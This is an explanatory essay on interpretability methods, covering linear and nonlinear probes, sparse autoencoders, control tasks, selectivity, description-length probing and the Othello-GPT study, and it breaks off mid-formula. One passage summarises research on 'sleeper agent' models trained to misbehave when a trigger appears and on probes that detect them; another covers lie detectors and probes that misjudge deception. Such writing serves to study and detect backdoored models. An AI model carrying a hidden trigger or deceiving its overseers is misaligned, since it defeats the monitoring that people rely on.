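# When an explanation method is more expressive than the computation it explains

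## What does it mean for an explanation to be more expressive than the model?

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A network computes long lists of numbers between its input and its output. People can't read these numbers directly, so researchers train a second model, usually much smaller, to extract information from them. From the second model's results, researchers might conclude that one layer of a language model encodes whether a sentence is true, or whether the subject of a verb is plural.

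The reading tool also performs a computation. A tool is *expressive* when it can compute many different functions, because of the operations it uses, its size or the knowledge it brings. An expressive tool may combine the network's numbers in a way that the network never does, and its user may then take the result for something the network represents.

### Layers, activations and features

A neural network is a chain of layers. A typical layer takes in a vector of numbers h, forms several weighted sums of them, and puts each sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so that ReLU(x) = max(0, x). The whole layer is then

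h′ = ReLU(Wh + c)

where W is a matrix of weights and c holds a constant offset for each sum. Training sets both. Weighted sums and ReLUs are this network's *primitives*, the basic operations out of which it builds everything else. An *activation* is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input.

Current language models are transformers, which compute an activation at every layer for every token (a word or part of a word). Their attention layers move information between tokens, and their feed-forward layers work on each token separately, much as in the formula above. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the residual stream as the channel through which the parts of a transformer exchange information. Because each layer adds to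 this total rather than replacing it, what an early layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it, even if no later layer ever reads it.

Researchers mostly look for meaning in *directions* within the space of activations. If a direction d stands for "this text is French", the sum of h's entries, weighted by the entries of d, measures how French the text is. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect this. A layer begins with weighted sums, so a neuron can detect a property stored along a direction in one step. The network would need more layers to recover a property stored in a curved or tangled form.

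A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called *superposition*. One of Elhage and colleagues' small trained networks represented five features, each absent 90% of the time, in two dimensions, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, because an active feature also registers as weak activity in neighbouring features. Superposition is well established in toy networks, but Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models.

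The word "feature" has no settled definition. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) use it in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* to mean a property of the input that most people would recognise. Barez and colleagues also require that the property make a causal difference to the model's behaviour, so calling something a feature already assumes that the network uses it. A safer definition of *feature* is any property of the input that a tool reports as represented in the activations, whether or not the network uses it.

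### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Two tools account for much of this work. A *probe* is a small model that researchers train, with labelled examples, to predict a chosen property from activations. A linear probe has the form

ŷ = g(Wh + c)

where ŷ is the prediction and g merely turns the weighted sums into, say, probabilities. A nonlinear probe puts one or more hidden layers where the single matrix W stands.

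A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a *dictionary*, a large set of directions, and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them:

ĥ = Dz, with z = ReLU(Wh + c)

The columns of D are the directions, and the entries of z are the amounts of each to add. Training pushes the rebuilt ĥ towards h while penalising the total size of z, so most entries of z are zero. Each entry is called a *latent*. Researchers inspect the texts on which a latent is active and give it a name such as "Arabic script" or "legal language".

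### Decodable and used

A property is *decodable* if a trained probe can predict it from the network's activations. It is *used* if changing only its encoding changes the network's later computation in the way we would expect from the property's meaning. For example, if a language model uses its encoding of "the subject is plural", changing that encoding to singular should make the next verb singular.

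A probe can show that information is decodable from a network's activations, but not that the rest of the network uses it, because the probe is not part of the network. In the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces this problem to the order of the steps. Researchers train the network on its original task, freeze it, collect its activations, and then train the probe on a different task. The original task plays no part in that last step, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the network uses the decoded information to perform it.

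There is direct evidence that probes can extract information a model does not use. In work that Belinkov describes, Abhilasha Ravichander, Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained networks on data in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the networks' activations. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites earlier findings of a more familiar kind, in which probes recovered the correct answer from a language model's activations while the model itself produced a false one, so the information was available but did not decide the output on those inputs.

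*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the type of ink available at the factory that printed it. A person who navigates by the map exploits only the information about the streets. Yetman therefore holds that a system represents something only if it can exploit the information it carries about that thing, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the internal state carrying the information helps cause that behaviour.

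### A network with two bits

A network small enough to check by hand shows how a probe can find a property that the network doesn't use. One layer holds two bits, a and b, each in its own coordinate. The next layer outputs 2a + b, the value of the binary number with digits a and b. The property is whether a differs from b, which is their exclusive or (XOR).

| a | b | Network's output, 2a + b | Does a differ from b? | Threshold reader: is a + b > 0.5? | Probe: ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) |
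|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | yes | yes | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | no | yes (wrong) | 0 |

The threshold reader in the table gets three cases right, and no choice of weights does better. It answers "yes" when w₁a + w₂b + c > 0. It is right on the two middle rows only if w₂ + c > 0 and w₁ + c > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. It is right on the top and bottom rows only if c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0. These two sums contradict each other. *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* (2026) notes that the observation goes back to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. XOR is still the standard minimal example of a problem that linear classifiers cannot solve.

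The probe in the last column gets all four cases right, but it does so with two subtractions and two ReLUs of its own. After the layer with the two bits, the network only doubles one number and adds the other.

The bit a is decodable, and the model uses it. Switching a from 0 to 1 while holding b fixed raises the output by exactly 2. XOR has no coordinate or direction of its own, so one can change it only by changing a or b, and doing so has no consistent effect on the output. Making the bits differ raises the output if they start at (0, 0) but lowers it if they start at (1, 1).

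Measuring information does not distinguish the XOR of a and b from the bit a, which the network stores outright. The standard measure is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If the four cases are equally likely, the activations carry exactly one bit of information each about a and about whether a differs from b.

Now suppose a second network also holds a and b in two coordinates, but its next layers compute and output ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a). This network does compute XOR. Its activations at the layer with the two bits are identical to the first network's, so any probe there will score the same on both. No method that uses only that layer's activations can tell the two networks apart, because they differ in the later layers.

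Using only linear probes removes the XOR error from this example, but a linear probe can still find information the network doesn't use. If the first network also receives a third bit in a third coordinate, and the output layer multiplies it by zero, a linear probe reads that bit perfectly even though the network ignores it. A property can also be linearly readable without having its own coordinate. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small ReLU network to compute, for every pair among 100 inputs, whether both were on. For any one pair, the neurons fell into four groups by the signs of their weights on the two inputs. Different weighted sums of these same groups give every other function of the pair, including XOR. With Newgas's typical weights, and ignoring noise from the other inputs, adding the two mixed-sign groups and subtracting twice the group with two negative weights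 gives 0.15 when the inputs differ and 0 when they agree. XOR is therefore linearly decodable from the network, even though the network wasn't trained to compute it.

### Three ways to exceed the network

A tool can use a *kind of operation* that the network doesn't. The two-bit probe, for example, applies ReLUs where the network only adds. A ReLU would not be foreign to a transformer, which has nonlinear functions in every layer, but a sudden jump would be. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) warns that its own more expressive encoder might overfit, since the underlying model has no discontinuities such as step functions. Some tools also iterate, refining an answer over many rounds where a layer gets one pass. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose the simpler SAE in *Towards Monosemanticity* partly because iterative methods might be "too strong".

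*Capacity*, meaning width or number of parameters, is separate from the choice of primitives, because a tool can have the same primitives as the network but more of them. Two bits, a and b, allow 16 yes-or-no properties. A linear threshold reader can compute 14 of them, all except "a differs from b" and its opposite. Four ReLU units are enough for all 16. ReLU(1 − a − b) is active only for (0, 0), ReLU(b − a) only for (0, 1), ReLU(a − b) only for (1, 0) and ReLU(a + b − 1) only for (1, 1), so a weighted sum of the four can attach any label to any case. A probe with these four units would succeed just as well on random labels, so its success would not be evidence about the property the researcher picked. Real probes face far more than four cases, but they only have to fit those in their data. Researchers measure how well a probe can fit arbitrary labels by using control tasks, which assign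 random labels to words.

Even a small linear probe can bring *outside knowledge* into an explanation, usually through its labels. Someone chose the concept "politician" and labeled the examples, and the probe learns whatever separates the positive examples from the negative ones. Gurnee and colleagues point out that if a dataset contains only politicians' names and random tokens, a probe for "is a politician" may be detecting "is a person". Language models that describe activations in words can bring in much more outside knowledge. The describing model may work out roughly what the original input was and then answer from its own general knowledge. If the activation encodes little more than the word "Paris", the describing model can still reply "the capital of France". Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found such failures to be severe and common in existing tools.

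"More expressive than the model" has to mean more expressive than what the trained network does with the activations of the layer being explained. A language model with billions of parameters is far more expressive overall than a probe with two hidden units, but the probe can still exceed what the model does with one layer's activations. The first two-bit network does so little with its activations that two ReLUs were enough to exceed it.

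### Tools that are too weak

The natural remedy is to keep the tool simple. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, let their probes read only a handful of neurons, partly to prevent memorisation. But a simple tool can miss properties that the network uses. In the second two-bit network, XOR is the only output, yet a linear probe at the layer with the two bits gets at most three of the four cases right. A researcher who concluded from the low score that XOR plays no part in the network would be wrong. Belinkov's review documents that early probing papers drew such conclusions fairly freely.

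SAEs have the same problem. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that the usual encoder, one round of weighted sums and a simple nonlinearity, cannot recover sparse weights accurately even in cases where recovery is possible. According to *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), every SAE design also assumes something about how concepts are arranged in the activations, which affects which concepts it can detect.

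*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) offers some evidence of what a weak reader misses in language models. Nadaf tested six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 12 simple tasks, such as giving an antonym or a past tense. For each task, Nadaf computed a *function vector*, the average difference between activations on prompts with worked examples and on prompts without, and added it to the activations to make the model do the task. The reader was the *logit lens*, which applies the model's own output layer to activations from earlier layers to see which words score highest. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, adding the vector worked but the lens did not reveal the right answer at any layer. Both thresholds were low, since the vector "worked" if accuracy was above 10%, and the lens failed if the answer was among its top ten words no more than 10% of the time. A nonlinear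 probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases, and no reader that Nadaf tried recovered it in the other five.

This is weaker evidence of hidden information in ordinary use than it may look. The lens read activations from plain prompts, and the vector came from outside, so an unaided model might never have relied on anything like it. Nadaf's test of the vectors themselves is stronger evidence. When put through the output layer, even vectors that steered a model with over 90% accuracy produced incoherent lists of words. The later layers were therefore responding to something that this method could not decode.

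### When a finding becomes evidence

How much this matters depends on what a researcher wants from the finding. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which decodability was enough. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied "sleeper agent" models, which are trained to behave badly only when the prompt contains a trigger. They took the average activation on a few prompts where the assistant answers "yes" to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", subtracted the average for "no", and used the resulting direction as a detector. It separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly, scoring above 99% on AUROC, a standard measure of ranking. That is enough for a detector, at least as long as the pattern holds on new inputs.

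MacDiarmid and colleagues' own explanation is that activations with and without the trigger lie so far apart that many different directions separate them. The direction's name came from the researchers' question, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the model represents its own behaviour as dangerous and acts on that.

Barez and colleagues consider it a misuse of probing to conclude that a model uses a property because a probe for it is accurate, or that the model does not encode the property because the probe is inaccurate. They extend this warning to judgements of a model's safety. A probe that itself computes "deception" from harmless features can wrongly suggest that the model has a deceptive motive. If the model does have such a motive but the probe is too weak to detect it, the resulting low score is easily mistaken for evidence that the model is safe.

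## How can one tell whether a probe read a property or learned it?

Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech from a language model's activations with 97% accuracy. The model may already sort words by part of speech, so that the probe only had to find the directions that separate them. But the probe could also score almost as well by identifying the word from its activation and memorising one tag per word, because most English words nearly always have the same part of speech. In that case, the probe learned the parts of speech from its training labels, and the activations supplied only the word's identity. Testing the probe on new sentences doesn't rule this out, because the same common words appear there too.

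In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring how far memorisation alone could take a probe.

### Random labels

A *control task* replaces the labels of a real task with random ones. Suppose the real task is tagging words with the 45 parts of speech used in the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-annotated English text. The researcher assigns each distinct word one of the 45 tags at random, with probabilities that roughly match how often each tag occurs in real text. The word keeps that tag in every sentence, so if "garden" is assigned "preposition", it is labeled a preposition throughout the training and test data. The researcher then trains a second probe of the same design on the same activations, using these labels instead of the real ones.

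The language model cannot have learned the random tags, and one word's tag gives no hint of another's, so the probe has to store each of them separately. Even a perfect memoriser has to guess at words it has never seen. If 95% of the words in the test text also occur in the training text, and guessing gets a tenth of the others right, the ceiling on accuracy is 95.5%. *Selectivity* is then a simple difference:

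selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A selective probe does well on the real labels although it is poor at learning arbitrary ones.

Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. ELMo has one layer that represents each word by itself, followed by two layers that mix in the context. These are the results for the first of the two contextual layers, in percent:

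| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 sums | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The five probes score nearly the same on part of speech, but their scores on the control task differ by almost 30 points. The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned the control task's invented tags nearly as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% is poor evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12 points on the control task, so nearly all of the larger probe's capacity was unnecessary for tagging.

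Even the plain linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right. ELMo's activations have 1,024 entries, so this probe has 45 × 1,024, or about 46,000, weights in which to store the tags. A probe's power to memorise can also depend on the operations it uses. The two probes with a bottleneck of 10 both have about 10,700 weights and differ essentially in the ReLUs that one of them applies to its ten sums. Control accuracy was 80.6% with the ReLUs and 64.0% without them.

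Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it didn't raise selectivity. Researchers use it to stop a model from fitting the training data much better than the test data. A memorised tag carries over to the test data whenever the word recurs, so memorising leaves little gap for dropout to reduce. Using smaller hidden layers, training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights did raise selectivity.

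Hewitt and Liang also trained probes on a harder task, finding each word's grammatical head, the word on which it depends. In the control version, an invented rule fixed whether each vocabulary word attached to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on real heads and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler bilinear probe scored only 89.0% on real heads but had a selectivity of 6.6. Hewitt and Liang did not conclude that the simpler probe was always preferable, since it may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure.

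Hewitt and Liang also looked at individual mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the probe with a hidden layer often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the treebank tags it as singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. They guessed that the larger probe had picked up signs of "plural" and signs of "proper noun" separately and combined them itself. If so, the error came from the probe's own computation on information in the network, as with the probe that computes XOR from two bits.

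### Does selectivity rank layers correctly?

Earlier studies had found part of speech slightly easier to decode from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang found the same with a linear probe, which was 97.2% accurate on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 on the first. They suggested that probes on the first layer rely on word identity, which is easier to decode there because the layer is closer to the input.

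Hewitt and Liang also passed ELMo's trained word vectors through a contextual layer with random weights. A linear probe on the output scored 96.3%, almost as high as a probe on ELMo's second trained layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6. Accuracy alone would suggest that training ELMo's contextual layers had added almost nothing by the second layer.

Selectivity doesn't settle which trained layer holds more grammatical information, because a layer loses selectivity simply by making words easy to identify, even if it also encodes part of speech very well. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) made a more direct comparison. It gave one probe the plain word vector together with the layer's activation, and another the word vector together with zeros. The difference between the two scores is what the layer adds to knowing the word. By this measure the first layer was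 still ahead for coarse parts of speech, at 0.22 bits against 0.20. Without the adjustment for word identity, the figures were 0.20 and 0.16, so easier access to the word explained about half of the first layer's lead. Selectivity is therefore safer for choosing between probes on one set of activations than for ranking layers.

### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that there is no difference between a probe that reads a property and one that learns it.

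They start from the assumption that probing is an attempt to measure mutual information. Let T be the tag and R the activation. The information that R carries about T is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag beforehand and H(T | R) is what remains once R is known. No one can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average loss in bits (its cross-entropy) is never below it. Subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter bound. It follows that researchers should use the best probe they can train, however large.

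The next step undermines the whole enterprise. A network computes its activations from the sentence S by a fixed procedure, and processing can't add information about the tag, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S), where R now stands for the activations of the whole sentence. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations either. In principle one could therefore recover the sentence from them, which means that nothing has been lost:

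I(T; R) = I(T; S)

This holds for any network that represents different sentences differently, including one with random weights. A perfect probe would measure how well parts of speech can be determined from English sentences, and nothing about the model.

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline, and replaced control tasks with *control functions*. A control function c keeps the labels but removes information from the activation. Theirs replaces the activation with a vector that depends only on the word. The *gain*, I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)), is the information that context adds. They estimated it for BERT, a language model trained on many languages, using fastText, a standard set of word vectors, as the control. For part of speech, the estimated gain was positive in only five of eleven languages, and below 9% of the total uncertainty in all of them. For the grammatical relation between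 two words, it was positive in all eleven and largest in English, at about 12%.

In the other six languages, the estimated gain for part of speech was slightly negative, although in theory the true gain cannot be below zero. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data, from which even a large probe could not learn to extract everything the activations contain. They accept that *ease of extraction* may be what researchers care about, and call for a proper definition of it.

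Pimentel and colleagues criticise two features of control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang call structure and randomness. Structure means that a word has the same label in every sentence, whereas in real English "love" can be a noun or a verb. Randomness means that the labels follow no pattern. Together these make the task so unlike language that a lookup table solves it optimally with no trained weights. Pimentel and colleagues also question penalising memorisation, since learning words is a large part of learning a language.

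The objection that a lookup table can solve the control task is less damaging than it sounds, since memorising should solve a test of memorisation. The objection about ambiguity is stronger, because it shows that the two tasks differ in more than whether their labels are real. A selectivity of 26.0 therefore doesn't mean that 26 points of the probe's accuracy came from the model and the rest from memory. Low selectivity can warn that a probe may have memorised its labels, but selectivity is a poor measure of how much it memorised.

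Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the original question in Pimentel and colleagues' own terms. A probe's loss has three parts:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

The last term measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible ones. A low loss can come from informative activations or from a probe that has learned the task well, which is the distinction Hewitt and Liang drew. Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are practically equivalent, which is less convincing. Their derivation treats the random labels as independent of the activations, but in Hewitt and Liang's task the word determines the label and the activation usually identifies the word. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language.

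The better answer, given by Hewitt and colleagues in 2021, is that probing should not try to estimate mutual information, because mutual information ignores how much work it takes to extract the information. An encrypted document carries exactly as much information about its topic as the readable version, yet decrypting it without the key would take an enormous amount of work. Hewitt and colleagues instead use *V-information*, which counts only the information that a chosen family V of probes, such as all linear probes, can extract.

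In the network with two bits, a and b, mutual information was the same for a and for XOR. With linear probes, V-information is still one bit for a but zero for XOR, because a linear probe can do no better on XOR than give both answers a probability of one half. If the probe can use two ReLUs, V-information for XOR rises to one bit. V-information therefore makes ease of extraction precise, but the researcher still has to choose the family V, and the definition doesn't relate that choice to what the network's later layers can do.

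### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to learn the labels, as well as its final accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is about 0.01 bits at p = 0.99 and one bit at p = 0.5. Bob also needs the probe, so the total includes the bits needed to send it.

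One way to account for this is the *online code*. Alice sends a small first portion of the labels without any probe, at log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits each. She and Bob then train identical probes on that portion, and she uses the probe's predictions to send the next, larger portion in fewer bits per label. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. The more data the probe needs before it predicts well, the longer the code, however high its final accuracy. Voita and Titov also used a *variational code*, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that take more bits to describe than they save.

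They applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The code lengths here are for the online code, in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors only | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
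| Second contextual layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the first contextual layer, the probe's accuracy differs by less than six points between real and random tags, but the code for the random tags is more than five times as long. The random tags take a little over half a bit per label, and the real tags take a tenth of a bit. The variational code gave almost the same result, with 470 thousand bits for the random tags and 85 thousand for the real ones. It also cut the probe's two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

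The word vectors are the most striking case because the probe was *more* accurate on random tags than on real ones. These vectors don't encode context, so "love" has the same vector as a noun and as a verb, which lowers accuracy only on the real task. The random tags still took many more bits to send. No probe can avoid this, because nothing about one word predicts another's random tag, so the code must include each word's tag at least once.

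Code length was also steadier than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probe sizes and depths on the word vectors. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them, while code length was shorter for the real labels in all ten. Researchers therefore don't have to search for a suitably selective probe, though, as Hewitt and colleagues point out, they still have to choose a family of probes.

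*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines this method with a control task to study Chronos, a model that forecasts time series. Under its test, a selective probe should shorten the code for the true labels but not for the control labels.

### A control task that depends on the network

Hewitt and Liang's reasoning assumes that success on random labels is the probe's own doing. A result by Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, shows that this is only partly true. They wanted to do without a separate probe, so they asked GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, for the part of speech directly. The question was a *prefix*, 200 trained vectors placed in front of the text, while GPT-2's own weights stayed fixed. They compared this with ordinary probes on two versions of GPT-2, the trained one and one with all its weights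 reset at random:

| Method | Trained: real tags | Trained: random tags | Selectivity | Random network: real tags | Random network: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| Nonlinear probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 | 38.84% | 35.76% |

Judged by the control task, prompting is the worst of the three methods, because it learned almost three quarters of the invented tags. On the random network, however, it barely beat always guessing the most common tag (12.58%), which suggests that the prefix can learn very little by itself.

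The two results can't both be accurate measures of how much the method learns on its own. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe, since all three methods did far worse on random tags when the network was random. A trained network doesn't contain the invented tags, but it can make words easier to tell apart, which a method must do to memorise their tags. Prompting may gain more from this than an external probe because the prefix acts inside the network, where every layer can help with the new task. Li and colleagues offer a version of this explanation but leave the question open.

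A random network can be an easy or a hard baseline, depending on what the researcher randomises. ELMo's untrained baseline kept its trained word vectors, and a linear probe on it learned about 76% of the random tags, more than a probe on the trained first layer did. Li and colleagues reset everything, including the word vectors, and the linear probe's control accuracy fell to 36%.

### Control tasks on recent language models

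Control tasks remain the usual check on probes. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) applied them to 25 models with up to 8 billion parameters, across six languages. For inflection, such as past tense or plural, selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the *lexeme*, the base form that "walk" and "walked" share, linear probes on early layers were 80% to 100% accurate, but selectivity was close to zero. The high accuracy is therefore no evidence that the models group related forms together. The activations may still encode word identity, since a probe needs to identify words to learn either lexemes or random tags. Linear probes were again more selective than nonlinear ones.

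Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a control task for part of speech in six languages and tested seven models. Selectivity was positive at every layer in all the languages except Igbo. They could not extend the method to news topics, because a topic belongs to a whole text and there is no single word to give a random label. For names of people and places, which often span several words, the right control was unclear. In both cases they used random networks instead.

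A control can also expose a false positive. Nadaf used a nonlinear probe to look for answers that the logit lens had missed. One task was to name an object's usual colour. The correct colour was among the probe's top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time on all six models, but control probes scored 88% to 99%. The task has only about eight colours, so a probe that lists colour words for every object will nearly always include the right one. On another task, naming the category a thing belongs to, the same kind of probe scored 94% on one model, while the control scored 17%.

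The colour test was uninformative. A probe that ignores the object already scores almost as high as possible, so a probe that uses the object has no room to score detectably higher. Nadaf goes too far in taking the zero selectivity as strong evidence that no decoder could recover the colour of the particular object, because the models may still encode it.

Some researchers choose their data so that memorisation doesn't help the probe. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, trained probes to count how often a letter occurs in a word. They left out the control task because no word appeared in both the training and test data, which made memorised counts useless. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports the same effect for probes on word pairs and triples. The control probe cannot generalise when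 the training and test sets have no pairs or triples in common. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) had earlier suggested comparing accuracy on seen and unseen words. Because the unseen words in an ordinary test set are mostly rare, it samples the two groups so that they are comparable.

Besides words, a probe might exploit an activation's position in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that separate successful from failed activations taken along a model's written reasoning. Success is more common at some positions than at others, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes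 beat this control, with AUROC higher by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other. *Excess Separability* (2026), which is about detecting whether a model has seen benchmark questions in training, requires the probe to also beat the best classifier that uses only superficial differences between the two sets of questions.

Controls of this kind don't help if the real labels have two meanings. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines lie detectors trained only on situations where the model is supposed to be truthful. In every training example, the true answer is also the answer the task calls for, so the probe may have learned either one. When the task calls for a lie and there are two possible answers, the two labels are opposites. A probe that tracks the answer the task calls for then scores below chance as a truth detector, even if the activations still encode the truth.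 Such a probe could be highly selective even though it doesn't track truth.

### Selective, and still not used

Control tasks and code lengths detect a probe that memorises, but not one that computes something simple. Suppose the network that outputs 2a + b receives one of the four pairs of bits for each word in a large vocabulary. The probe with two ReLUs gets XOR right for every word. With random yes-or-no labels, the same probe does little better than chance, because there are only four different activations and each is shared by thousands of words with mixed labels. If half the words have differing bits, accuracy is 100% on the real task and about 50% on the control, so selectivity is as high as it can be. The code is also very short, since a few examples are enough to learn the rule, yet the network never computes XOR. Barez and colleagues describe high selectivity as a sign that the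 activations genuinely encode the property, but whether that is right depends on what "encode" means.

Letter counting may be a real case of a probe computing the property itself. Datta and colleagues found that linear probes could decode letter counts from models that could barely beat guessing at the task, and they infer that the models often compute the right count and then suppress it. Their interventions on the models are a separate test of that claim, but the probe alone can't establish it. If an activation encodes which letters a word contains at which positions, a linear probe can add up the occurrences itself, and it will do so just as well for words outside its training data.

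Selectivity and code length also can't show whether the network uses a bit that it stores. Suppose a bit marks nouns, but the next layer multiplies it by zero. A linear probe for nouns would be highly selective and have a very short code, just as it would if the next layer used the bit. To find out whether the network uses the bit, a researcher has to flip it and see whether the output changes.

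## When a nonlinear probe succeeds and a linear one fails, what has been found?

Suppose a linear probe fails to predict a property from one layer's activations, but a probe with one hidden layer predicts it almost perfectly. The network may store the property in a form that no weighted sum can extract but that its later layers may decode, or it may store simpler properties, each along its own direction, which the probe's hidden layer combines into the property. Selectivity can't distinguish these cases, because a probe that computes the XOR of two stored bits can be as selective as one that reads a single bit.

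### Linear probes combine features too

Switching to linear probes doesn't rule out the second reading. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a model with one direction for "red" and another for "triangle", each with a value of 1 when it applies and 0 when it doesn't. The two values add up to 2 for a red triangle, 1 for a red square or a blue triangle, and 0 for a blue square. A linear probe that applies a cut-off of 1.5 to this sum finds every red triangle, although the model has no feature for red triangles.

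Comparing average activations for red triangles, blue squares, red squares and blue triangles can show whether the network or the probe combines "red" and "triangle". For any weighted sum of the two features, the values for a red triangle and a blue square add up to the same total as those for a red square and a blue triangle (with weights of 1, 2 + 0 = 1 + 1). A feature that is active only for red triangles breaks this rule, since its totals are 1 and 0. If the averages follow the rule in every direction, a probe for "red triangle" can only be combining the two simpler features. If they break it, the network has already combined them, though perhaps only as a by-product. In Newgas's network, for example, XOR was readable without having been a training target.

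Real models may well compute such combinations only in later layers. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for a person's gender, whether the person is alive, and particular sports. They think a model would more naturally represent "living female soccer player" with three such neurons than with a dedicated one. A probe would then do badly when it reads one neuron and well when it reads all three. The scores would be the same if the model instead had a single feature for the combination, stored in superposition across three neurons.

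### Black and white, or mine and yours

The best-known test of the two readings uses a small transformer that plays Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games. It received only the list of squares played and learned to predict a legal next move. Its predictions were illegal 0.01% of the time, which raised the question of whether it kept track of the board.

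Each probe had to classify every square as black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong 20.4% of the time, and the best probe with one hidden layer 1.7%. About half the squares are empty on average, and emptiness is easy to read because it depends only on whether anyone has played there. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be wrong about 25% of the time, so the best linear probe did only somewhat better than that.

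Li and colleagues also ran both probes on a copy of the network with random weights. The nonlinear probe's error never fell below 25.4% on this copy, hardly better than the linear probe's 26.7%. The nonlinear probe's success on the trained network therefore depended on something that training had put into the activations, rather than on the probe working out the board from the list of moves by itself. What training had added didn't have to be the colour of each disc.

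They then tested the nonlinear probe by intervention. To change one square, they adjusted the activation x in small steps,

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

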